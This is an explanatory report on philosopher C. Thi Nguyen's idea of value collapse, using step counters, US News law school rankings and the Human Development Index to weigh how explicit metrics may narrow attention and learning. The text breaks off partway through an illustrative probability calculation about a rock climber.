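# Value collapse: whether making values explicit as metrics can deaden the values they measure

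## The claim and the terms it uses

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, uses the term "value collapse" for one way people can stop learning what matters to them. They state a value very explicitly, often as a number, which then guides their attention. As a result, they no longer have the experiences that would show them what it leaves out. The idea belongs to ethics and the theory of value. Nguyen developed it alongside another of his ideas, value capture, which is easy to confuse with it.

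*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a long European trip that a relative of Nguyen's had planned with two old friends, whom he calls John and Shelley. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they called off dinners on days when they were short of their target. Nguyen guesses that the pair never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they had to weigh, and no device measured art or friendship.

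This story is weak evidence. Nguyen heard it from one disappointed travelling companion, and he acknowledges that he is guessing at what John and Shelley were thinking. They may have preferred walking to opera all along and used the step goal as a polite excuse. The story is more useful as a test case, because several different things could have gone wrong in it, and people who complain about metrics tend to confuse them.

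### Health and steps

In this report, a value is something a person or group cares about and uses to guide and judge action in some part of life. Health is one example. When Nguyen describes what he wants from being healthy and fit, he mentions feeling good in his body, doing complicated physical tasks comfortably, and losing the clumsy, broken feeling he gets from too much time at a laptop. He finds it hard to express, and his list is plainly incomplete. Health in this sense is a rich value, meaning that it has many aspects, requires different things in different circumstances (such as rest the day after an injury), and has never been fully put into words.

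An explicit value has fixed criteria for what counts as meeting it. "Walk ten thousand steps every day" is an explicit value, and anyone who can read a step counter can tell whether the walker has met it. The criteria need not be numerical. Someone who resolves to exercise outdoors every day, and counts nothing done under a roof, also holds an explicit value.

Explicitness comes in degrees. Nguyen describes a sensible policy for himself, which is to exercise each day until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling. He can follow this consistently because he recognizes the feeling. A large institution could not write it into its rules, because different employees would apply it differently. Institutions need criteria that people from many backgrounds can apply with the same result. Nguyen calls values spelled out to that extreme "hyper-explicit".

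A metric is a standardized number that people use to record or compare how well something is going. Step counts, grade point averages and citation counts are all metrics. A proxy is a measure or goal that stands in for something harder to observe or aim at. A walker who can't tell from day to day whether her health is improving may use her step count as a proxy for it. She could also use a proxy that isn't a metric, such as being able to climb four flights of stairs without a pause.

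The same step count can therefore play different roles in a person's life. If a walker only glances at it out of curiosity, it is only a metric. If she aims at it for the sake of her health, it is also a proxy. If reaching the number is what she cares about, and she judges her days by it, it has become an explicit value. Nguyen does not object to a controlled proxy, which is a metric that a person chooses, checks and discards in light of richer values. For example, after a few months the walker asks whether she is happier, whether her body works better and whether she feels less awkward, and she keeps, changes or drops the step goal accordingly. But people slide from one attitude to the next without noticing. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

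### Four complaints about one number

The mildest complaint about a step counter is that it is inaccurate. It doesn't record a morning of canoeing, so the day's total is a poor measure of how much the wearer exercised, let alone how healthy she is.

A different complaint about a metric is that people game it. If an employer pays a bonus for steps, someone will eventually attach their step counter to a dog. Gaming is a common example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less accurate once someone makes it a target.

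In value capture, someone who wears a step counter comes to care about the count instead of the health it stood for, and she goes out to finish her steps though her knee hurts. This can happen even if the counter is accurate and she never cheats.

Value collapse limits what a person can still learn about what is valuable. Someone who measures her exercise only in steps doesn't bother with canoeing, so she never has the quiet mornings on the water that might have taught her that exercise can be good in ways she had not thought of.

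These complaints call for different remedies. A better sensor, or a second one for the canoe, corrects the inaccuracy. Ending the bonus removes the reason to involve the dog. Neither does much for the captured walker, who wanted the number for its own sake and recorded it honestly. Nguyen suggests that value collapse may be a problem that no improvement in the metric can fix. His fullest short statement of this is in the University of Oslo's *C. Thi Nguyen* (2022), the notice for a talk he gave to a research group on attention. He writes there that mission statements, lists of learning outcomes and attempts to quantify well-being always seem to omit something crucial, perhaps because the metrics tried so far are just bad, or perhaps because something is wrong with making values fully explicit at all. He pursues the second explanation, and the debate over value collapse is largely about whether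 he is right to. If bad metrics are the whole explanation, the sensible response is to build better ones, and value collapse is only a complaint about accuracy.

The complaints are hard to tell apart in real cases because people with different motives can behave in the same way. Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened to American law schools after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Many schools dropped distinctive missions, such as serving poorly represented local communities, and worked on their rank instead. The administrators may have kept their old values throughout. A fall in the rankings reduced donations and student interest, so they had strong reasons to pursue a higher rank even if they did not believe in the rankings. But most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings directly,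 and Nguyen counts them as the clear case of capture.

Collapse is even harder to observe. A captured student will name the ranking if asked what she wants from law school, but someone whose values have collapsed lacks the experiences that would let her report a loss. If Nguyen's guess about John and Shelley is correct, they were captured. Whether their values had also collapsed depends on things the story leaves open, such as whether they would have noticed how much they were enjoying an opera if someone had dragged them to one.

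### Capture without collapse, and the reverse

In Nguyen's short definition, value capture happens when a person or group takes a value from an external source and adopts it without adapting it to their own circumstances. His full definition adds conditions about what the value was like before and how far the new one dominates. Value collapse depends on how explicit a value is, regardless of who wrote it. The two often occur together because the values institutions hand out are mostly explicit, but one can occur without the other.

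Nguyen's career looks like a case of capture that stopped short of collapse. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, a post on a news site for the philosophy profession, he recalls entering the subject because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned of a survey-based status ranking of journals and departments, and he became obsessed with climbing it. To publish in high-status journals, he wrote mostly technical papers on arcane issues, which bored him. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, an episode page from a podcast on design, nobody had ever told him to care about the rankings, and he nearly left philosophy before he abandoned them and went back to following his curiosity. He had let the ranking govern his working life, which is capture on any reasonable reading. But he still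 felt bored, and he took the boredom as a sign that the ranking left something out. A philosopher deep in value collapse would not have felt that boredom, or would have dismissed it as irrelevant to success.

In the reverse case, a woman might decide on her own, without any device or institution, that only running five kilometres before breakfast counts as exercise. If that rule keeps her from ever trying a climbing wall or a dance class, it can close off her learning as thoroughly as a Fitbit could.

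Nguyen describes something close to this at the scale of an organization. In a story he admits to having slightly fictionalized, the humanities departments at his university joined forces against budget cuts and needed a few clear demands for the administration. They settled on a fast 5 percent increase in faculty positions and a longer campaign to raise the representation of people of colour by 20 percent. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and for variety of intellectual interests among new hires, but nobody could see how to track these over the years as representatives changed, so the departments left them off the list. He calls the danger value swamping, in which people help to write a shared specification of their values and it then dominates their own reasoning. He does not present the episode as value collapse, but it shows that a group can produce a narrow, explicit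 value by itself, with every member taking part, and such a value is enough for collapse to begin.

### How the idea developed

Nguyen's work on metrics grew out of his work on games. His first book, *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), is about what players do when they take on a goal that someone else has designed. In a game the goal is artificial and its criteria are explicit, so players know exactly what they should be doing and how well they have done it. Nguyen regards this clarity as one of the great pleasures of games, a rest from the complexity of ordinary values. He worries about what happens when people use metrics to bring the same clarity to activities that are not games.

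He was using both terms by the autumn of that year. The University of British Columbia's *Colloquia 2020* (2020) carries the abstract of his 2 October 2020 talk, "Value Capture and Value Collapse", which describes collapse as one of several harms that follow from capture. A person who internalizes a narrow metric attends to less and loses contact with experiences that might have helped her values keep developing. Nguyen gave the Cardiff Annual Lecture, "Value Collapse", on 17 October 2022 (Cardiff University, *Value Collapse*, 2022). Its abstract, which also appears in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Value Collapse*, doesn't mention capture. It attributes collapse to clarity itself, on the grounds that a very clear value sets firm boundaries on what matters and presents the question of what matters as settled. The difference between capture and collapse is much easier to see in this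 later version.

Nguyen also changed his account of what is wrong with capture. In *Value Capture*, a talk with the same title as the later paper, Nguyen (2021) argued that people who internalize metrics damage their own autonomy. By 2024 he had dropped that argument because he had learned from philosophers, especially feminist critics, that even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others. The 2024 paper lists three possible harms of capture: lost autonomy, excessive explicitness, and standardization. Nguyen argues there only for the third, saying that values built to work across a large institution will fit particular people badly. For excessive explicitness, he refers readers to "Value Collapse", forthcoming in the *Royal Institute of Philosophy Supplements*.

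That article does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026, so the case for value collapse rests on the lecture abstracts and a few remarks in the 2024 paper. It is a sketch rather than a full argument with replies to objections, and it is less developed than the case against capture.

The most recent statement of the wider view is *The Score*, a book for general readers published on 13 January 2026. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) reports that the book's guiding question is why scoring systems bring so much joy in games and drain the life out of things in official rankings. The book may also have given the word "collapse" a second use. A reader's online notes, *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, describe a "social value collapse" in which captured people outcompete everyone else, gain power, and use it to strengthen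 the metrics that favoured them. This claim is about who gets ahead in an institution, and the claim about attention and learning could be true even if captured people had no competitive advantage.

### What Nguyen does not claim

Nguyen says he is not arguing that value capture is always wrong. He treats it as a trade-off in which people gain efficiency but end up with values that fit them less well, and he thinks they usually see the gain and overlook the loss. The trade-off can be worthwhile for goals such as cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates. These require huge numbers of people to work together, and a precise shared target helps them do so. He finds it much harder to see what anyone would gain from a single shared standard for fitness, good music, or running a family.

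In an Audible interview, *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he said the danger lies in an attitude that develops over time, when people stop choosing and designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. He is also cautious about value collapse, which he offers in the Cardiff abstract as "one possibility" for why explicit metrics cause trouble when people adopt them as life goals.

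## How a value becomes a metric and why people adopt it

Most of the metrics that people come to care about began as administrative records. Officials had to compare many distant cases and wanted a figure that would mean the same thing for all of them. That requirement explains much of what metrics leave out, but not why people start to live by a figure they could have treated as a record.

### From hides to acres

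To explain how metrics are made, Nguyen relies mostly on the historian Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (1995) traces how quantified arguments such as cost-benefit analysis came to dominate politics and management. Porter holds that qualitative knowledge is rich but hard to understand outside its original context. A teacher's written description of a pupil, for instance, makes full sense only to readers who know something about the school, the assignment and the child. A teacher who turns the description into a number discards most of this context. People unfamiliar with the context can then understand the number and add it to others of the same kind. The number is portable because it lacks the context, so restoring all of it would make the number less portable. Porter wants to know what each kind of knowledge is good for, and he does not conclude that quantification is always bad.

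One of his examples is the hide, an old English measure of land. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so its size varied from place to place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family needs 60 acres in a fertile valley but 180 acres on poor upland soil. A king wants to reward two soldiers equally, one with valley land and the other with upland, and will give away 240 acres in total. If each soldier gets 120 acres, the grants are equal in area, but the valley grant will support two families and the upland grant only two thirds of a family. If each gets one hide, the first receives 60 acres, the second receives 180, and both can support a family.

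For this purpose the hide is the better measure, but the king's clerks can't use it. Deciding how much land makes a hide requires knowledge of the soil, the weather and the movements of game, which only local people have. The clerks also can't catch an assessor who favors his cousin by counting the cousin's 90 acres of valley as a single hide. Nguyen does not dwell on that problem, but it is a good reason to prefer acres, which anyone with a measuring chain can check. Porter argues that measures like the acre replace measures like the hide as government becomes larger and more centralized.

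A clerk could improve on the plain acre by counting each valley acre as three upland acres, which would give the right answer in this example. But he would need a standard list of soils and inspectors who all read it the same way, and his figures would still omit anything not on the list, such as a late frost. With enough effort he can lose less information, but he will still lose some as long as people who have never visited the land must be able to use the measure.

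James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, looked at the same exchange from the side of the institution that receives the information. In *Seeing Like a State*, as Nguyen reports it, Scott argues that large institutions, corporations as well as governments, can manage only what reaches them in a standardized form, which he calls "legible". If the land office records acreage and nothing about soil, its staff will not notice that the upland soldier is going hungry, however decent they are. Nguyen stresses that the argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. A charity with branches in forty countries has to compare them somehow, and it will have the same difficulty.

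School grades are a more familiar case. Nguyen cites a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that early grading schemes differed from school to school, carried little weight and served mainly to encourage learning. Schools standardized grades because administrators and employers wanted to interpret them without knowing the teacher. A teacher who only wants to help a nursing student and a future journalist write better can give each of them different written comments, without a grade. A grade puts both essays on one scale, and a grade point average combines years of such judgements so that an admissions officer can sort thousands of applicants in a spreadsheet and discard everyone below a cutoff.

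### When a metric takes over

People can use measures such as acreage and grades without caring about them. A farmer can report her acres to the tax office and still love the farm for its orchard. Value capture requires more than using a measure, and Nguyen's full definition sets three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or only half formed. Second, they are immersed in a larger setting, often an institution, that offers them an explicit version of such a value, typically simplified, standardized or quantified. Third, this version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

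Nguyen uses "dominate" in a strict sense that excludes many cases. Someone who treats her step count as information or as a controlled proxy is not captured. Neither is a future immigration lawyer who wants a highly ranked law school for the influence it will bring her, as long as she would give up some rank for a school that teaches activist work better. Learning a value from other people doesn't count either, if the learner goes on to reshape it. When a friend introduced Nguyen to jazz, he began with what she loved in it and slowly found what moved him. Consent makes no difference. If a man buys a Fitbit hoping it will control him, and it does, he is as captured as someone who didn't expect it to.

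The definition also covers people who had no settled value to lose. A student who has never worked out what she wants from a legal education can take the ranking as a ready-made answer. This may be the more worrying case for value collapse, because she has no earlier experience of caring about something else to compare with caring about the ranking.

Capture can change what people say they value, or only how they apply it. In wholesale capture, the stated value changes. Someone enters a career for the joy of it, ends up wanting only the money, and says so. In what Nguyen calls application capture, the stated value stays the same, but people use the metric to judge whether they are living up to it. An academic might say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each article's success by its citations and model the next one on whichever was cited most. Nguyen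 suspects that application capture is just as common as the wholesale kind. It is certainly harder to detect, because the academic would still give the same answers to a questionnaire about her values.

A better test of whether a metric has replaced a person's own judgement is what she concludes when the two disagree. An academic whose favourite paper goes uncited has let the citation count override her judgement if she decides that the paper must have been a failure, but not if she decides that other people have missed something. Even this test leaves many cases unclear. Nguyen distinguishes a controlled proxy from application capture by whether the person regularly reflects on the proxy in the light of her full values, and he does not say how regularly. Many people who have worn a step counter for years haven't thought about why for some time, but could give a sensible answer if asked.

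### Why people take metrics to heart

People could use metrics as what Nguyen calls "the trade language of bureaucracies", without adopting them as their own values. He offers several reasons why people often adopt them anyway.

The simplest reason people adopt a metric is that numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists call the felt ease of processing information cognitive fluency, and they have found that people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before or if it is printed in a more legible font. This habit has some basis, since people process information more easily in fields they know well, but repetition and clear type have no bearing on whether a statement is true. Nguyen suggests that numbers also feel easy to process, and so credible, because everybody is so used to them. Their association with science may give them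 further authority. An applicant may therefore trust a school's rank over her own vague sense that she would be unhappy there.

This extension from fonts to metrics is Nguyen's own suggestion, and it is somewhat too broad. Most people find a page of regression coefficients very hard to read, even though the digits are familiar. They find a single score or an ordered list easy, because they can see at a glance who is ahead. That would explain the appeal of a law school ranking better than it would explain any general deference to numbers.

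Metrics also make it easier to justify oneself to other people. A philosophy department might be choosing between two job candidates. One professor argues that the first candidate's work is strange and will look important in ten years. Another points out that the second has four times as many citations. The dean, who is a chemist, can assess only the second argument. The department may start hiring based on citation counts even if nobody in it believes in them. Nguyen thinks that belief tends to follow, because being able to explain something is usually a sign of understanding it, so a value that is easy to explain seems well understood. This sign is unreliable for metrics, which are easy to explain across contexts because somebody has already removed whatever depended on context.

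Sharing a metric brings relief as well as advantage. Much of what people value comes from their particular histories, and they often fail to explain it to others. Nguyen's examples include trying to explain the love of some weird old comedy, or the comfort of a sour cabbage casserole on a bleak day. Two people who both want more followers can easily understand each other's goal.

The attraction of metrics that Nguyen has written about most is the clarity that players enjoy in games. A metric can bring some of that clarity to work or exercise by making success obvious and letting people compare their achievements. But a player drops the goal when the game ends, while someone who treats citations as points will judge her working life by them for decades. On Nguyen's account, metrics can attract people this way even if nobody designed them to be enjoyable, because administrators need targets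 that are narrow, fixed and easy to apply, and players like the same features in a game.

Some people buy a Fitbit or sign up for the language app Duolingo because they know that points will get them to do what they already want to do but keep putting off. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends such uses by arguing that they make monotonous tasks fun. Nguyen grants that they can give people more control over their own lives. A clear rule helps people act consistently from day to day, so wanting clarity is reasonable in itself. But he worries about what else people accept along with that clarity.

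### The law school rankings

The most detailed evidence that any of this happens comes from Espeland and Sauder's work on American law schools. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007), a report for the Law School Admission Council, describes their methods and early findings. They held 140 long interviews with deans, other administrators, faculty and staff, covering 70 of the roughly 200 accredited schools. They also visited seven schools, briefly interviewed 92 prospective students at an admissions fair, had an assistant follow an online forum for applicants over eight months, and analysed several years of admissions statistics. They sought variety in the long interviews and asked each person to recommend others, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of effects than of how common each effect was.

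At the time, *US News* based 40 percent of a school's score on its reputation among academics and practising lawyers, 25 percent on selectivity (mostly the test scores and grades of entering students), 20 percent on jobs and bar passage, and 15 percent on resources such as spending per student. The number of volumes in the library counted for 0.75 percent. The magazine gave every accredited school a rank or at least a tier, so no school could avoid being publicly compared with the others.

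Schools moved money towards whatever would raise the score. Some spent more on marketing to impress the people who filled in the reputation survey, and more on merit scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores. Managing the rank became a large part of the job for admissions and careers staff. Most of the administrators disliked this, and in 2005, 173 of 181 deans signed a public letter condemning the rankings. They complied anyway, because applicants, employers, alumni and university presidents were watching the same list. One new dean had believed as a professor that the school should disregard the rankings completely, but once in office no longer saw that as an option.

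Nguyen does not count the schools as a clear case of capture, because incentives are enough to explain all this. But in the interviews, administrators described faculty who were devastated when their school dropped a tier, and some deans thought the magazine's criteria fairly measured their own performance. This looks a little like application capture, though a professor may also be devastated because the drop will make it harder to hire good colleagues. At least one dean resisted entirely, telling each entering class to be proud of the school's place in the bottom quartile, because the school took chances on students and sent many of them into public service.

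The rankings almost certainly influenced applicants. Sauder and Espeland followed the same schools over several years, so that lasting differences between schools would not distort the result. A school in the top tier received about 180 more applications a year than it would have in a lower tier, and about 19 more for each place it rose within the top tier. A higher rank also slightly raised the share of admitted students who chose to attend. At the admissions fair, students rated the influence of the *US News* rankings at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for other guidebooks and 2.18 for parents.

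But a ranking can influence applicants heavily without capturing their values, and the same report describes students using rankings sensibly. In earlier interviews that Sauder and Espeland reanalysed, one of students' main reasons for attending to rank was that they expected employers to care about it. They had grounds to expect this, since 72 percent of respondents in a survey of representatives of 139 law firms said that the rankings affected how they saw law schools. On the forum, applicants asked each other whether to take a scholarship from a lower-ranked school or pay for a higher-ranked one. Those applicants were still weighing rank against other things, so they don't fit Nguyen's definition of capture.

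Nguyen accepts that some students were only responding to employers, but cites Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, for the finding that a majority cared about the rankings directly. The Russell Sage Foundation's page for the book describes applicants who internalized rankings as expressions of their own abilities. This is much better evidence of capture than any count of applications, since a student who feels she is worth less because a school has slipped is doing much more than planning a career. Testimony of this kind makes the applicants the clearer case, though how large a share of them it fits is much less certain.

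It is also somewhat unclear what the rankings replaced. Nguyen describes an earlier time when applicants read about schools' missions, visited, talked to people and thought hard about what they wanted. Sauder and Espeland's interviews began more than ten years after *US News* first ranked law schools, so they depend on people's memories for that period. Nguyen also repeats the claim that there were no law school rankings before *US News*, but the 2007 report mentions a list of the top nine that academics had published in the 1970s. Lawyers had long known which schools were prestigious, and some applicants who now chase rank would have chased prestige then. The magazine made the order exact, extended it to every school in the country and revised it each year.

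### After the withdrawals of 2022

On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would no longer take part in the U.S. News rankings. Its dean, Gerken (2022), wrote in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* that Yale had ranked first every year but had never let that guide its decisions, and that it had recently put money and effort into projects that improved the school but lowered its scores. *‘Profoundly flawed’* (Hurtado and Maglione, 2022) reported that Harvard withdrew the same day. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reported that Berkeley, Stanford, Columbia and other prominent schools soon followed, while some lower-ranked schools were reluctant to leave.

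If Gerken's description is accurate, Yale was not captured, because a captured school would not knowingly have spent money in ways that lowered its score. But a dean explaining a controversial decision has good reason to describe it this way, and Yale had less to lose from the decision than any other school. The hesitation among lower-ranked schools also fits the incentive explanation. In an interview about the rankings, Good Authority noted that schools that had refused to cooperate had almost always fallen. *US News* used to fill in missing figures with its own estimates, which Sauder and Espeland report were nearly always low.

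The boycott grew to more than 60 schools but did not end the rankings. *US News* changed its method so that it no longer needed their help, as Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* explains. The University of Pennsylvania's law school stopped submitting data in 2022 but still received an overall score (97) in April 2026, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). That same month, Stanford took first place alone and Yale fell to a tie for second. Yale had been first or tied for first in every previous annual ranking. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026) attributes the change to employment and bar passage.

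Those outcomes now count for far more than they did when Sauder and Espeland were writing. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) gives the newer weights.

| Part of the score | Mid-2000s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and bar passage | 20% | 58% |
| Reputation | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Faculty and other resources | 15% | 7% |

The change was large enough that TaxProf Blog treats the rankings from 1990 to 2022 separately from those since 2023. After 2022, an applicant who wanted only to attend the best-ranked school would have had to look for rather different qualities in a school, even though her own views hadn't changed.

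Frye and Ryan, both law professors, doubt that many such applicants are left. They ranked the schools for each year from 2014 to 2023, using only the test scores and college grades of entering students. They reasoned that schools compete for students with strong records, so the schools that students prefer will end up with them. They then checked whether a school that rose in *US News* one year attracted a stronger class the next. A rise hardly ever made a difference. In the first seven comparisons, the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship between the changes in the two rankings and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that the *US News* rankings have become irrelevant to prospective students.

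Their data don't support a conclusion that strong. Most schools move only a few places in a year, and the strength of an entering class varies for many other reasons, so a real effect of rank could easily go undetected. The overall order of schools in their own ranking is also similar to the *US News* order, as they acknowledge. The result does count against the most extreme version of capture, in which an applicant would switch schools because number 31 and number 32 had changed places. A study described in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) similarly found that students gave little weight to small differences in rank, except at the very top. Frye and Ryan also found, in earlier work, that schools with a strong religious or ideological identity attract better-qualified students than their *US News* rank would predict, so some applicants evidently still want something that the magazine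 doesn't measure.

So the claim that rankings displaced every other consideration looks too strong for today's applicants, though it may have been true of those who wrote on forums in 2003. The new figures are still broadly consistent with the claim that many applicants think of schools in tiers and of themselves as belonging to one.

### Whether only bad metrics do harm

An obvious objection is that *US News* made a bad ranking. It counted library books and asked people for opinions about schools they barely knew. Perhaps adopting a good metric as one's own value would be fine.

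Nguyen answers that an institution needs a metric to apply the same criteria everywhere, but this uniformity makes the metric a poor guide for one person, who does better with criteria adjusted to her own life. The ranking's later history gives him some support. Jobs and bar passage are surely better measures than library books, yet someone who wants to work for a small immigrant community still has to decide how much an overall employment rate should matter to her.

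The legal scholar Jeffrey Stake built an online Law School Ranking Game that let people choose the factors and their weights. Such a ranking would suit an applicant better than the magazine's. But she could not expect an employer to have heard of it or her friends to be impressed by a school's place on it, and their opinions were among her reasons for caring about rank.

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) is a harder test for Nguyen, because thoughtful people designed it for a public purpose. The UN Development Programme first published it in 1990, in a report that the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq directed. It gives every country scores for health, education and income, each between 0 and 1. In the version that the UN has used since 2014, the health score is life expectancy minus 20, divided by 65, so that a life expectancy of 85 earns full marks. The education score is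 the average of two fractions, adults' mean years of schooling out of 15 and the years that a child entering school can expect out of 18. The income score runs from 100 to 75,000 dollars a head on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of income adds the same amount. The index is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 72, an average of 7.5 years of schooling for adults and 12.6 expected years for children, and an income of about 10,300 dollars a head. It scores 0.8 for health, 0.6 for education and 0.7 for income. Its Human Development Index (HDI) is the cube root of the product of these scores, about 0.695. Multiplying the scores means that wealth can't fully make up for bad schools. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 have the same ordinary average but give an HDI of only 0.68. The formula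 leaves out political freedom and the gap between rich and poor.

Nguyen relies on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's study of the index's reception in *The Seductions of Quantification*. The index's designers published the ranking with a long report on the many aspects of quality of life, and stated clearly that the ranking grossly oversimplified it. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments around the world came to care a great deal about moving up the list, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that the index captured entire cultures of government.

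The explanation that worked for law schools is harder to apply here because there is no concrete reward, but it could still hold. A minister whose country climbs eight places can announce it before an election, and the opposition will criticise one whose country falls behind its neighbour. But being very interested in rank doesn't count as capture unless the ranking also dominates what governments do about health and schools. Merry's account is more convincing about the qualifications. The people who calculated the number printed the qualifications next to it, and the number still circulated without them, much as Porter would have predicted.

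Haq wanted the index to be crude. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who helped develop it, wrote in the UN's *Human Development Report* for 1999 that he had at first objected because he thought no single number could represent anything as complicated as human development. Haq replied that readers would look respectfully at tables of social statistics and then go back to using gross national product, because it was one convenient number. Only another single number could compete with it, one that was just as crude but took more account of how people lived. Sen came to think that Haq had been right, and that the index had drawn readers into the detailed tables behind it.

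Sen and Merry disagree about whether people read the rest of the report, and both may be right about different readers. A journalist who opened it for the ranking may have gone on to read the chapters on schooling, while a finance ministry only noted its country's rank. Haq's argument holds up even if Merry is right about nearly everyone. He was comparing the index with national product, which politicians already treated as the measure of a country's success. If governments are going to fix on some number anyway, the HDI at least gives them a reason to care whether their citizens can read.

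This makes the quality of a metric more important than Nguyen's answer suggests, at least for governments. His argument depends on a mismatch between measures built for large institutions and the lives of particular people and small groups. A national government is a large institution that has to compare distant provinces using figures all its officials can apply, so the mismatch is smaller and a better index does remedy part of the problem. Someone who judged her own life by its contribution to the national HDI would be much more like John and Shelley with their Fitbits, but there seem to be no known examples of this.

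## How explicit values can close off attention and learning

Nguyen's argument for value collapse, unlike his complaint about poor fit, would apply even to a metric that suits its user well. A step count might be a good guide to exercise when a woman adopts it, but five years later, following it might keep her from finding out that she would get more from dancing.

### The four steps

Nguyen set out the argument in his 2022 Cardiff lecture. The philosopher Dylan White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, reduces it to four steps, which in slightly different words are:

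1. Values direct attention.
2. Explicit values draw sharp limits on attention.
3. The experiences that might lead someone to improve her statement of a value mostly lie outside those limits.
4. So a person in the grip of an explicit value has no motive to look where its gaps would show.

The steps form what White calls an "inattention feedback loop". What a person values affects what she attends to, which affects what she experiences, and some of the experiences she misses would have changed what she values. Every step combines something true by definition with something that needs evidence, so a reader can easily accept the whole argument just because parts of it are true by definition.

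Directing attention is partly what it means to value something. If a man says he cares about birds but never looks up when one flies over, his friends will doubt him. Nguyen goes further in the University of Oslo notice, where he writes that values affect what people look at, how carefully they look, and what they investigate. Only evidence can establish how strong this effect is, since noise, habit and fear direct attention too. Hardly anyone will doubt that people notice different things when they come to care about something new, as new parents suddenly notice playgrounds. If people kept noticing the same things as before, Nguyen's claim would be false.

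The claim about sharp limits is much more doubtful. An explicit value by definition draws a sharp line around what counts, but the argument works only if attention stops at roughly the same line, which the definition doesn't guarantee. A woman who knows that her canoe trip adds nothing to her step count can still enjoy watching a heron. Nguyen grants in the 2024 paper that people with narrowed values can still see what lies outside them, but says they give it little energy or dismiss it as unimportant, as when a businessperson who thinks that only money matters immediately dismisses art and philosophy. "Attention" here therefore means something closer to interest, or willingness to investigate, than to eyesight. That makes the claim more plausible but also harder to test, because an experiment on what people see won't show what they are willing to explore.

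A fair test of whether fixed criteria make people explore less would compare two people who care equally about the same thing, one with such criteria and one without. If the first explored as widely as the second, this step in the argument would be false. They must care equally because someone obsessed with cooking will neglect other things whether or not she has ever written down what makes a good meal. White is sympathetic to the argument but warns against taking this step for granted, and looks to laboratory work on reward and attention to support it.

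Whatever an explicit value omits lies outside its criteria by definition, but pursuing the value can still produce evidence of the omission. A walker who pursues her step count until her knee hurts has learned that health sometimes requires rest. A novelist who aims at a thousand words a day may find after a month that the chapters are dull. People can often tell from pain, boredom or exhaustion that something is wrong with a goal, but they are less likely to discover in this way a good they have never experienced, such as a quiet morning on a lake. Nguyen's claim that the useful experiences mostly lie outside a value's criteria is therefore plausible for missing goods but doubtful for harms. It would be false if people usually found out what their metrics omit by pursuing them hard enough.

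The argument holds even if a person's basic values can't be mistaken and she can only improve her knowledge of how to satisfy them. Suppose a climber basically wants enjoyment, and difficulty is only her idea of how to get it. If she attends only to difficulty, she stops learning what else she might enjoy. The argument fails only for a climber who wouldn't care about the pleasures of graceful movement even if she discovered them, and she loses nothing by not noticing them.

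Even if the first three steps are true, they show only that the explicit value gives its holder no reason to look elsewhere. Her other values, her friends or boredom could still give her one. John and Shelley, for example, were travelling with somebody who wanted to take them to the opera. The conclusion that she has no motive at all also requires that the explicit value dominate the relevant part of her life. Value capture would make that true, and so would a rule of her own that she held just as firmly.

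White insists that such a person can attend to other things and merely isn't motivated to. The difference matters in practice, because if John could respond to an opera but had no wish to hear one, a free ticket and an insistent friend might change his mind, whereas if he had lost the capacity, he would go and be bored. White is not entirely consistent, and also writes that attending to anything beyond the explicit value becomes increasingly difficult. Nguyen's own wording favours the claim about motivation, since the abstract on the Royal Institute of Philosophy page describes people as "less willing" to attend to things outside the boundary.

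### The climber and the difficulty score

Nguyen's own history as a rock climber partly fits the argument and partly counts against it. As he tells it in the 2024 paper, he began with the goal most new climbers adopt, to advance up the generally agreed scale of difficulty. His climbing days were full of exhaustion and dread, and his failure to progress tormented him. Then he started looking for the most elegant routes and tried to climb them delicately and with control. He became more sensitive to the details of his movement, and he came home from climbing trips restored.

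*Prospect* magazine's *C Thi Nguyen: All a game* retells the version in *The Score*, which adds a fellow climber's advice. Nguyen badly wanted to complete a climb one level above anything he had done, and the more he wanted it, the worse he climbed, until the other climber told him to savour the moment. After that he paid more attention to the joy of moving.

A simple calculation shows how much a score might delay such a discovery. The numbers are invented for illustration. A climber goes out 100 times. On each outing on which she attends to how she moves, she has a 10 percent chance of discovering the worth of elegant movement. On the other outings she has no chance. She has a 0.9 chance of missing it on any one attentive outing, so her chance of missing it on all of n attentive outings is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

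chance of discovery = 1 − 0.9^n

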